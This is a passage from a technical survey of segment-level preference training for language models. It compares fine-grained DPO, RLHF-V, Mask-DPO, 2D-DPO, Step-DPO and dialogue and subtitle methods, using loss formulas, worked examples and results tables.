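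Their method, fine-grained DPO, does not need pairs. It treats each span as a training example of its own and sorts it into one of three classes: preferred, dispreferred or neutral. Let $s$ be the span and $x$ everything before it, including the image, the prompt and the earlier part of the description. The loss uses the span's log-ratio

$$\rho = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(s|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x)}$$

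and depends on the span's class:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\ln\sigma(\beta\rho) & \text{if the span is preferred} \\ -\ln\sigma(-\beta\rho) & \text{if it is dispreferred} \\ 0 & \text{if it is neutral} \end{cases}$$

Each span now has its own strength factor, which solves the problem of DPO stopping too early on a pair. In the earlier example, the false claim that the Danube is the longest river in Europe still had a log-ratio of −2, but the other sentences had already driven the margin to 4, shrinking DPO's coefficient on each token to 0.0018. With the same β of 0.1, fine-grained DPO would still push the false claim down with a coefficient of 0.045, about 25 times as large, because progress on other sentences doesn't change this span's strength factor.

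Giving up pairs weakens the theoretical basis of fine-grained DPO. In DPO, the partition function cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. With a single span there is no second term to cancel it, so the loss is based on the assumption that good spans should become more likely than under the reference model and bad ones less likely. According to the token-level theory, the ideal implicit reward of a span is its advantage, which may well be zero for a true but unremarkable statement. Fine-grained DPO makes such a statement more likely anyway, so it is better seen as a sensible rule of thumb than as a consequence of DPO's derivation.

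The rule worked fairly well. Human raters measured the share of truthful words in descriptions of 50 new images, leaving out analysis. Training with the rule raised this share from 71% to 83% when the model always picked the most likely token. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a reward model on the same labels and used it to pick the best of several descriptions. The best of 16 scored 82% and the best of 64 scored 87%. Training directly on the labels therefore did about as well as picking the best of 16 descriptions, without the extra computation each time someone uses the model.

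The result depended on how the researchers treated spans labelled as analysis. Ignoring these spans gave the 83%, while marking them as dispreferred gave only 70%, slightly worse than no training. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that this is because InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis. If training makes that sentence less likely, the model also becomes less likely to stop, and it may generate false details once it has run out of accurate ones. The penalised sentence contained no factual error, but the labels didn't capture its role in the structure of the response.

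Descriptions also became slightly more generic after training. A model can avoid false details by giving fewer details, and this doesn't lower its score on the share of words that are truthful.

### Corrections that count five times

Marking "Adriatic" as false doesn't identify "Black" as the right word. If training makes "Adriatic" less likely, the lost probability goes to whichever alternatives are likely under the model, which may include other wrong seas. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) made this criticism of fine-grained DPO in *RLHF-V* and asked annotators to rewrite false segments instead. Training then uses the corrected response as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one.

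The dataset contains corrections for 1,400 prompts about images. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

RLHF-V also changes the loss. Wherever DPO uses the log-probability of a response, it uses a weighted average over the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{unchanged}} \ln \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{corrected}} \ln \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\right]$$

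$y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. In an 80-token response with 8 corrected tokens, $N$ is 72 + 40 = 112, so the corrected tokens make up 10% of the text but 36% of the total weight. Dividing by $N$ prevents long responses from having larger log-ratios merely because they have more tokens.

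RLHF-V combines a new kind of data with a new loss, and the evidence for the data is much stronger than the evidence for the loss. With 200 corrected examples, the model had about the same hallucination rate as with 2,200 ranked pairs from an earlier project, LLaVA-RLHF. This tenfold difference is large, even though the comparison is not entirely fair. The corrected responses came from the model that Yu and colleagues were training, while LLaVA-RLHF had collected its pairs for a different model. Making two or three corrections to a response also probably takes more human work than comparing two responses.

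The effect of the weights is harder to see. The next table shows the share of answers to 146 questions in which human annotators found at least one error of each kind. Muffin is the starting model.

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| Fine-tuned on short visual questions | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Then ordinary DPO on corrected pairs | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
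| Then DPO with weights instead | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

Half of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of short questions with human answers, before any preference training. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs removed another 7.6 percentage points. Adding the weights removed the last 2.0 points, or three answers out of 146. With the weights, six fewer answers had errors about positions, but four more had errors about numbers. These differences are too small to show that the weights helped.

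A plausible reason for their small effect is that the two responses in each pair differ only where an annotator made a correction. In ordinary DPO, the text before the first correction cancels out of the margin, so the pair already contains a good deal of information about where the fault was. The next section examines pairs of this kind.

In more recent work, the model does some of the writing that people did before. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the spans they liked or disliked and to explain why. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one by one, from left to right, and each version of the response formed a preference pair with the next. This method didn't require a trained scorer or human-written corrections. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary rankings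 or on complete rewrites.

### Leaving out sentences on the wrong side

Mask-DPO keeps ordinary pairs of complete responses but drops two groups of sentences from the loss: the false ones in the chosen response and the true ones in the rejected response. Let $\rho_i$ be the log-ratio of sentence *i*. The two sums that remain are

$$M_+ = \sum_{\substack{i \,\in\, \text{chosen} \\ i \text{ true}}} \rho_i, \qquad M_- = \sum_{\substack{i \,\in\, \text{rejected} \\ i \text{ false}}} \rho_i$$

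and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta M_+ - \beta M_-\big)$$

In the earlier Danube pair, the mask drops the log-ratios of the false claim about the Adriatic in the chosen response (+8) and of the three true sentences in the rejected response. This leaves 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 on the chosen side and −2 on the rejected side. At β = 0.1, the margin is 1.4, compared with 4 under DPO. The loss is 0.22 instead of 0.018, and the coefficient on each remaining token is 0.02 instead of 0.0018. Training on the pair would continue, concentrated on the three true sentences in the chosen response and the one false sentence in the rejected response.

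Masking the claim about the Adriatic removes the direct reward for the error but does not penalise it. The error becomes less likely only if it also appears in rejected responses, or if training on other sentences affects it. Similarly, the mask prevents a direct penalty on the rejected response's true statement that the river ends in the Black Sea, but does not reward it. Masked sentences also remain in the context, so the model still learns to write the last chosen sentence as a continuation of an answer that has just named the wrong sea.

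Protecting true content in rejected responses may matter a great deal. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that three models learned new facts through continued pre-training, then lost accuracy during ordinary DPO. Qwen3 lost the most, 0.359, and only 13% of its rejected responses were factually wrong. Gemma 4 lost only 0.011, and 73% of its rejected responses were wrong. This is not proof, since there are only three models and they differ in many other ways, but it is what we would expect if DPO suppresses true statements in rejected responses.

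To compare DPO with and without the mask, Gu and colleagues had the model write 32 answers to each of about 8,000 training questions and used ANAH-v2 to label every sentence. They then graded the answers to the test questions with ANAH-v2, which judged whole sentences, and with FactScore, an independent method that counted smaller facts.

| Training | Correct (ANAH-v2) | Correct (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|
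| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| DPO | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 25.56% |

As counted by ANAH-v2, ordinary DPO cut false sentences per answer from 2.7 to 1.2, while true ones fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.5. Mask-DPO cut false sentences to 0.9 and raised true ones to 3.1. This looks like the benefit the mask should bring.

But ANAH-v2 had supplied the training labels as well as the evaluation scores, so the model may partly have learned to write sentences that ANAH-v2 rates well. The mask made little difference when measured with FactScore. Correct facts rose from 5.7 to 5.9 per answer, and incorrect ones fell from 19.0 to 18.6. Gu and colleagues argue that the model did not seriously exploit the scorer, because both evaluators rank the methods in the same order. The matching rankings support the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain.

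They also tested the model on biographies, a task it had no training examples for. The share of correct facts rose from 30.29% to 39.39%. The number of incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.57 to 15.24, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 16.83 to 12.16. The model dropped about 3.5 incorrect facts for every correct one. Many readers would accept that trade, but the percentage alone doesn't show the loss of correct facts. This test did not include a model trained without the mask, so the mask itself may not be responsible for the changes.

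One of the paper's examples shows such a loss. Asked what a *hei-tiki* is, the original model correctly said that this Māori pendant is usually made of greenstone, but added several unsupported details. After training, the model no longer mentioned the material and wrote that the pendant's exact purpose was not well documented. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), a paper on models that describe images, argues that training should reinforce correct content while penalising false content, since the false part of a response is often small. Mask-DPO does only one of these in each response, reinforcing the correct sentences in the chosen response and penalising the false sentences in the rejected one.

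### Scores for every sentence

A true sentence can still be unhelpful or unclear, so 2D-DPO replaces the true-or-false label with scores for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score each sentence from 0 to 4 on each aspect, so they did not train a scorer for their main experiment. They combined the five scores into a weighted average, with correctness weighted at 40%, helpfulness at 30% and the others at 10% each.

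The method selects the same number of sentences from both responses. If the shorter response has *N* sentences, 2D-DPO takes the *N* highest-scoring sentences from the chosen response and the *N* lowest-scoring ones from the rejected response. It matches the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, and so on, and applies a small DPO loss to each match:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D-DPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln\sigma\big(\beta\, a_k\, \rho^{+}_k - \beta\, b_k\, \rho^{-}_k\big)$$

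Here $\rho^{+}_k$ and $\rho^{-}_k$ are the log-ratios of the matched sentences, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are multipliers that increase with the sentences' scores. The published code gives a sentence with the top score twice the multiplier of one with the bottom score, and rescales the multipliers to average 1.

This makes sense for the chosen response, where better sentences should get a stronger upward push. But a higher score also means a larger multiplier in the rejected response, so the loss pushes its better sentences down harder. Selecting the lowest-scoring sentences can compensate for this, but only if the rejected response has more sentences than the chosen one. Otherwise *N* equals the number of sentences in the rejected response, and the method selects all of them.

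The Danube pair shows the difference between the methods. Each response has four sentences, three of them true. Suppose true sentences score 4 and false ones 0. With β = 0.1 throughout, the coefficients on each token at the start of training are as follows.

| Method | True, in chosen | False, in chosen | True, in rejected | False, in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.050 | +0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
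| Fine-grained DPO | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
| Mask-DPO | +0.050 | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |
| 2D-DPO | +0.057 | +0.029 | −0.057 | −0.029 |

Of these methods, only fine-grained DPO penalises the claim about the Adriatic. 2D-DPO still rewards it, though only half as strongly as the true sentences around it, and penalises the true sentences in the rejected response more than the false one. (RLHF-V is not in the table because it needs corrected versions of the responses.)

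Li and colleagues compared 2D-DPO with ordinary DPO on three benchmarks, using GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers. The benchmarks included Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and AlpacaEval 2, whose results were corrected for length. The researchers also tested a version of 2D-DPO that used only the helpfulness scores, which shows how much sentence-level scoring contributes without the other four aspects.

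| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 25.1% | 30.7% | 7.31 |
| | DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 7.28 |
| | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 29.8% | 31.1% | 7.31 |
| | 2D-DPO | 30.3% | 31.5% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 25.4% | 27.1% | 7.25 |
| | DPO | 25.9% | 31.7% | 7.20 |
| | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | 26.7% | 31.8% | 7.34 |
| | 2D-DPO | 27.0% | 32.1% | 7.44 |

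The gains over DPO are small but consistent. On Arena-Hard, 2D-DPO scored about one point higher, but the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two points in each direction. Training with a helpfulness score for each sentence beat ordinary DPO in all six comparisons, and adding scores for the other aspects brought a further gain each time. Segment labels probably helped, but not by much on general instructions. The unusual treatment of rejected sentences may have limited the gains, though the paper doesn't test the opposite weighting.

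In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues trained a scorer after all. They used it to label new responses over three rounds of training, and Qwen2-7B's Arena-Hard result rose from 28.3% after the first round to 30.7% after the third. The scorer made it easy to keep labelling the policy's latest responses, but it was a 72-billion-parameter reward model, about ten times the size of the policy.

### The cost of labels

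All these methods need segment labels, which take more work to collect than whole-response labels. Whole-response labels need only one decision per pair, and many public datasets already contain them.

Wu and colleagues found that marking the errors in one answer took annotators about 6 minutes and cost $1.65. Ranking answers to the same question took just as long, because annotators had to read and compare four of them. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Annotators also agreed with each other more often about specific errors than about which answer was better. But for the same money, ranking produced up to six preference pairs, while marking produced labels for only one answer.

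Segment labels can require very little extra work when a model does the labelling. Gu and colleagues used sentence labels to calculate a factuality score for each response, which they needed to choose their pairs. The mask reused those labels, so Mask-DPO required no more labelling than the ordinary DPO run it beat. A team that already has a dataset of ranked pairs would have to label the sentences as an extra step.

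In some tasks, the format of the output shows where errors can occur. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) trains models to turn patients' own words into a structured record. Most tokens in such a record are brackets, quotation marks and field names, which do not affect whether it is correct. The method gives these tokens a weight of zero, so only the contents of three fields count. This requires no annotator or scorer, but it cannot show which of the remaining tokens are actually wrong. Free-flowing text also rarely has a format that makes this kind of weighting possible.

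### When the labels are wrong

Segment labels contain mistakes, and their effect depends on the method. If ANAH-v2 overlooks a false sentence in a chosen response, Mask-DPO rewards that sentence, as ordinary DPO would. If ANAH-v2 wrongly flags a true sentence there, Mask-DPO leaves it out of the loss. In either response of the pair, a wrong label at worst makes Mask-DPO treat a sentence as ordinary DPO would or omit a useful one. In fine-grained DPO, a wrong label reverses the direction of training for that segment, so the model learns to avoid a true statement or repeat a false one. In RLHF-V, a mistaken correction counts five times as much as the text around it.

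Mask-DPO's tolerance of labelling errors is limited. The mask removes sentences from the margin, so training on a pair can continue for longer and keep changing the probability of any mislabelled sentence that remains.

When Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores on 500 examples, a majority of five people accepted its correctness scores 94.9% of the time and its helpfulness scores 87.3%. These people judged existing scores, which is an easier test to pass than matching independent human scores. The trained scorers in Fine-Grained RLHF were less accurate. The relevance scorer correctly labelled 69.6% of clauses, and the accuracy scorer 77.8% of sentences. Training on them still reduced factual errors. In the same paper, the scorer for overall preference picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time. Imperfect segment labels may therefore still be better than the whole-response labels they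 replace.

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel over a large dataset, but systematic ones don't. If a scorer always accepts a certain kind of confident falsehood, training on its labels will not remove that falsehood and may spread it. The choice of scorer can make as much difference as the choice of loss. Gu and colleagues compared their ordinary DPO run with FactTune, another DPO method, which differed mainly in using FactScore to choose its pairs. When scored by ANAH-v2, DPO with ANAH-v2's labels reached 68.44% and FactTune 56.83%. This gap is larger than the one the mask produced, though here too ANAH-v2 was used to grade a model trained on its own labels. When scored by FactScore, the two methods were less than a point apart.

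### Faults that span several segments

All these methods assume that a fault has a location, but its exact boundaries are often unclear. Wu and colleagues found that two annotators rarely marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and therefore used whole sentences as the unit for accuracy. But if one of four capitals listed in a sentence is wrong, Mask-DPO treats the three correct names as false too. Gu and colleagues consider sentence labels too coarse for this reason and expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but they know of no scorer that can supply them.

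A harder case is an error that makes later sentences wrong. Suppose an answer states that the Danube empties into the Adriatic and continues: "Ships from Vienna can therefore reach that sea without leaving the river." A scorer that reads the second sentence on its own terms may find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, a training method unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, propose a way to pass the blame along. Each sentence has a risk score between 0 and 1, and a separate annotation records which earlier sentences it relies on. A sentence's effective risk is the highest of its own score and those of the sentences that directly support it:

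$$\tilde r_j = \max\Big(r_j,\; \max_{i \,\to\, j} r_i\Big)$$

The arrow means that sentence *j* relies on sentence *i*. If the claim about the Adriatic has a risk of 0.9 and the sentence about ships has a risk of 0.1, the effective risk of the sentence about ships also becomes 0.9. Xu and colleagues apply this in supervised fine-tuning, where it makes the model less confident in risky factual statements. The rule could also be used to choose which sentences Mask-DPO drops, but they don't test this.

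Contradictions are different because either sentence may be fine on its own. If one sentence gives the Danube's length as 2,850 kilometres and a later one gives 2,500, labelling the second as the error is right only if the first is correct. Labelling both would penalise a true statement.

An omission has no tokens to mask or weight. Wu and colleagues dealt with missing information by scoring the whole answer, and Li and colleagues included completeness among their five aspects. Mask-DPO has no equivalent and picks the chosen response by its share of correct sentences, so an answer with only three sentences, all true, ranks above one with ten true sentences and one false one. This may help to explain why the biographies lost correct facts along with the incorrect ones.

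## Training on pairs that differ in one segment

Masks and token weights make the loss treat segments of a response differently. Another approach keeps the loss nearly unchanged and changes the pairs instead. If both responses begin with the same text and first differ at the faulty segment, ordinary DPO trains only on what differs. RLHF-V's corrected pairs work partly this way, and several methods rely entirely on this approach.

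### A shared opening drops out of the loss

Call the shared opening $u$, the chosen continuation $a$ and the rejected continuation $b$. The log-probability of each response is the log-probability of the opening plus that of the continuation, so the DPO margin is

$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(u|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u|x)} + \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x,u)}\right] - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(u|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u|x)} + \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(b|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x,u)}\right]$$

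The first term has the same value in both brackets and cancels:

$$\text{margin} = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x,u)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(b|x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x,u)}$$

The opening now appears only as context. One can treat it as part of the prompt, and the derivation of DPO still holds because both continuations then have the same partition function.

Text shared by both responses cancels in the DPO loss only if it comes before the first difference. Suppose two answers about the Danube differ only in the sea named in the third sentence, the Black Sea in one and the Adriatic in the other. The fourth sentence has the same words in both, but the model computes its probability after different text, so its two log-ratios can differ. Many methods therefore end both responses after the segment that differs.

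Unlike masks, pairs that differ in one segment can also handle omissions. The chosen continuation contains the missing sentence, and the rejected one is what the model wrote instead.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, regard the cancellation as a defect. In their example, two calculations both begin "5 + 4 = 9 and 9 + 2 =", but one ends in 11 and the other in 15. DPO trains only the last token, so it does not reinforce the correct steps before it. In one of their datasets, shared openings made up 28% of the text. The cancellation is a drawback if the aim is to reinforce good reasoning, but it is desirable when isolating a fault.

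### One wrong step out of three

Suppose somebody buys four pens at 3 euros each and a notebook for 5 euros, pays with a 20-euro note, and asks how much change to expect. A model answers:

1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 euros.
2. With the notebook, that makes 12 + 5 = 18 euros.
3. The change is 20 − 18 = 2 euros.

The second step is wrong. The third is a valid subtraction from a wrong total.

This solution can be the rejected response in three kinds of pair. The chosen response can be a complete correct solution in different words, a complete correct solution that starts with the same first step, or just a corrected second step. With β = 0.1, the coefficients on the faulty solution's steps at the start of training are as follows.

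| Step | Different wording throughout | Same first step | Second step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 + 5 = 18 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 20 − 18 = 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 | not in the pair |

In the last column, the cancellation continues into the second step. If the correction reads "With the notebook, that makes 12 + 5 = 17 euros", the first tokens to differ are the totals, and they account for nearly all of the comparison. Training on pairs this similar can have side effects, which the next section covers.

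Both versions of the step start from the same value, so under the theory of token rewards, the ideal margin depends only on the expected outcome after each version. The margin is small when the step contains an error that the model usually corrects later.

### Dubbing, line by line

*Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which each response has many segments. The model translates 35 lines of film or television dialogue at a time, and each translated line should take as long to speak as the original. A speech program measures both durations. A line that runs a second too long gets a penalty of 1.72, and one that runs a second short gets 1, because overruns disturb the picture more.

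Since the better of two complete translations may still have many lines that are too long, the method, SSPO, builds a pair for each line:

1. The model writes 20 translations of the line, given the translations already chosen for the lines before it.
2. The program removes duplicates and the fifth of the candidates that two translation-quality models rate lowest.
3. The candidate with the smallest penalty becomes the chosen translation and the one with the largest becomes the rejected translation.
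4. The chosen translation joins the opening for the next line.

The program skips lines with fewer than four distinct translations, such as "Good morning", and lines whose best and worst candidates have nearly the same penalty. The loss is the sum of ordinary DPO losses, one for each remaining line. Training all the model's parameters this way damaged the output format that matches each translation to its line, so the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters.

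They compared SSPO with two versions of DPO trained on whole responses. In the first, the model wrote complete translations, which were chosen or rejected based on their total penalties. In the second, the chosen response combined the best candidate for every line, and the rejected response combined the worst. The table gives the average penalty for translations from Chinese (lower is better).

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B, English | Qwen2.5-14B, Thai | GLM-4-9B, English | GLM-4-9B, Thai |
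|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.423 | 0.362 | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| DPO, complete translations | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.358 |
| DPO, built line by line | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.431 | 0.360 |
| PPO, one reward per line | 0.315 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.301 |
| SSPO | 0.272 | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.254 |

DPO hardly changed the durations, while SSPO cut the penalty by between 29% and 45%. One line went from "Do you still remember what the Spirit King told you?" to "Do you remember what the Spirit King said?" This shortened it from 2.37 to 1.97 seconds, still longer than the 1.52 seconds of the Chinese original. But in English, the share of Qwen's lines within a tenth of a second of the original rose only from 20% to 25%, and more lines than before were too short. Professional translators who compared the SSPO and fine-tuned versions of Qwen saw little difference in overall quality.

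### Comparing lines after different openings

Cui and colleagues explain DPO's failure by the openings. For a response of *n* lines, DPO's margin is β times

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_i\,|\,x,y^+_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_i\,|\,x,y^+_{<i})} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_i\,|\,x,y^-_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_i\,|\,x,y^-_{<i})}\right]$$

where $y^+_i$ and $y^-_i$ are the *i*-th lines of the chosen and the rejected response, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the lines before them. The tenth chosen line follows nine chosen lines, and the tenth rejected line follows nine rejected ones. The paper argues that this isn't a fair comparison of the two lines, and that the model gets no guidance on how to improve any particular line.

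The objection holds for single lines, since a comparison of two tenth lines also reflects the quality of the first nine. In the ideal model, however, these effects cancel over the whole response, so different openings blur the credit each line receives without changing the policy that DPO would ideally reach.

The main reason for DPO's poor result is probably its single strength factor rather than the openings. In the version built line by line, the program had picked every chosen line for its good timing and every rejected line for its bad timing, so almost no line should have been pushed the wrong way. To see the effect of the strength factor, suppose training has opened a gap of 0.3 between the two log-ratios on each of 35 lines. With SSPO's β of 0.5, one line has a margin of 0.15 and a strength factor of 0.46, so SSPO keeps training it. If DPO used the same β, the whole response would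 have a margin of 5.25 and a strength factor of 0.005, and training would nearly have stopped.

SSPO also had more comparisons to learn from. Its data contained about 10,000 lines, which the paper equates with some 600 whole responses. No experiment gave each line its own loss while keeping the different openings, so the results can't separate these explanations. PPO came second without using pairs, which suggests that a signal for each line matters a good deal by itself.

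### Subtitles, with a weight for each line

*From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor method, adaptive local preference optimisation (ALPO), which aims for vivid subtitles instead of well-timed ones. Vividness can't be measured directly, as timing can, so a general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, scores up to 15 sampled translations of each line from 0 to 100, along with a human translation where one exists. The chosen translation is picked at random from the top three. The rejected one is the third-lowest, because the very worst would make the comparison too easy.

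ALPO changes the loss more than SSPO does. ALPO drops lines with three or fewer distinct translations or with scores that are close together, and gives more weight to lines with more distinct translations. Each line also has its own β, equal to the score gap between its two translations divided by the largest such gap in the prompt. If the largest gap is 20 points, a line with a gap of 10 gets a β of 0.5. At the start of training, this line's gradient gets half the weight of the gradient from the line with the largest gap, leaving the other weights aside. ALPO therefore uses some of the information about strength of preference that ordinary DPO discards.

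ALPO also varies the opening, filling it partly with chosen translations and partly with random candidates, because in use the model won't always have written the best possible earlier lines. Both translations in a pair still follow the same opening.

Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Instant, graded the results. The table gives their average scores for vividness, all for Qwen2.5-14B.

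| Training | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.2 | 54.9 |
| DPO, complete translations | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| DPO, built line by line | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| PPO | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| ALPO | 76.6 | 81.6 |

ALPO clearly performed better, and its accuracy scores rose as well. But ordinary DPO also made large gains, about half of ALPO's when the pairs were built line by line. Both papers therefore go too far in arguing that whole-response methods are unsuited to such tasks.

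An ablation in the same paper weakens it further. Without the rule for dropping lines and the weight for varied ones, ALPO scored 67.4 from English to Chinese, two points below DPO with pairs built line by line. This version still compared translations that followed the same opening and gave every line its own loss, so much of ALPO's lead over DPO seems to come from choosing which lines to train on. Human translators confirmed part of ALPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning. From English to Chinese, they found its translations more vivid in 38% of comparisons and less vivid in 21%. They did not compare ALPO with DPO.

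### The first wrong step in a solution

Lai and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics earlier, in their 2024 method Step-DPO. They proposed it because DPO penalises the correct steps before an error in a rejected solution. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step. The method keeps the correct steps before it as the opening, with a correct next step as the chosen continuation and the wrong step as the rejected one. It leaves out everything after the wrong step and trains with the unmodified DPO loss. The public dataset has about 10,000 examples, built from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH.

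In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) retested the method on four small models from 2023 and 2024. They used the versions of two models that Lai and colleagues had released, and ran the public code themselves for the other two. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, then on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
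| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest. Step-DPO improved seven of the eight results, each by less than two points. On two harder sets of problems, one from university courses and one from China's 2023 university entrance exam, it lowered accuracy in five of eight cases and raised it in two. Step-DPO avoided the damage that DPO caused, but DPO's drop from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K looks more like a failed training run than an effect of coarse labels.

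### Scoring every step instead

Xu and colleagues make two complaints about Step-DPO. It learns nothing from the steps after the first error, and it depends on GPT-4 or human annotators to find that error. Their own method, Full-Step-DPO, goes back to pairs of complete solutions and weights every step. If a scorer gives step *i* a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the step's weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the chosen solution,} \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \;\text{ in the rejected one}$$

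Training therefore puts more weight on raising the probability of good steps in the chosen solution and lowering the probability of bad steps in the rejected one. 2D-DPO does the opposite in the rejected response. The method requires a trained reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

The researchers call this scorer a process reward model, but by Lambert's definitions it is an outcome reward model, because its labels come from final answers. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a solution as good if the answer was right and as bad if it was wrong. These labels don't identify which step was wrong, but the scorer can still learn to tell good steps from bad ones because bad steps turn up more often in failed solutions.

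The weights also differ little within a solution. With the paper's γ = 0.5, the largest can be at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the smallest. Weights this even can hardly explain the gap between DPO's 27.3% and Full-Step-DPO's 89.3%. Full-Step-DPO's lead over Step-DPO, between 0.3 and 3.2 points in the table, is more believable. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because Full-Step-DPO also made its own pairs from the same problems, choosing the four best-scored correct solutions and the four worst-scored incorrect ones for each.

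Zhang and colleagues had covered every step without a trained scorer. Their model generates ten possible next steps, the same model evaluates whether each is likely to help, and the search continues from the best five. After the search, every step on the selected path becomes a chosen continuation, and the alternatives that branched off at the same point become rejected ones. The opening shared by both sides of a pair cancels out of the DPO loss, but earlier pairs train the steps in that opening. Across seven datasets and three small models, training on these pairs scored 2.1 to 3.3 points higher on average than imitating the selected paths. Training on pairs of complete paths did worse than training on pairs of steps on the one dataset where the researchers tried it.

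### Several turns of a dialogue

In a negotiation, one better remark may achieve nothing unless the next remarks build on it. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) therefore train on several consecutive turns in *SDPO*. They use SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two models play characters with private goals. GPT-4o scores each character on reaching its goal (0 to 10) and on the relationship between the two characters (−5 to 5).

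The procedure starts from dialogues with a goal score below 7. GPT-4o looks for a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better. The program goes back to just before that turn, samples five new endings and keeps the best one if it improves on the original. GPT-4o then picks the segment of the new dialogue that made the difference, and the program takes a segment of equal length from the original. This gave 1,019 pairs, 89% of them with three-turn segments. The loss adds up the log-ratios of the trained model's turns and leaves out its partner's.

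The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first in conversations with a copy of itself and then with GPT-4o. All the methods start from the model in the first row, which had learned by imitating GPT-4-turbo. The ALPO scores come from the later subtitle paper, which reports results for its method on the same benchmark.

| Training | Goal, with itself | Relationship, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
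|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 | 2.97 |
| ETO (whole dialogues) | 8.29 | 3.39 | 8.02 | 3.03 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 | 3.16 |
| ALPO | 8.41 | 3.56 | 8.21 | 3.19 |

Single-turn DPO resembles Step-DPO, since it trains only on the first turn that differs. In this comparison, it did worse than training on whole dialogues, and SDPO, which trains on segments of intermediate length, did best. The differences between the stronger methods are small, and Ma and colleagues report a single test run.

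SDPO's success also counts against a strict version of the objection about different openings. Only the first turn in each stretch follows the same history in both dialogues, because the characters have said different things by the second turn.

### Why the two stretches must have equal length

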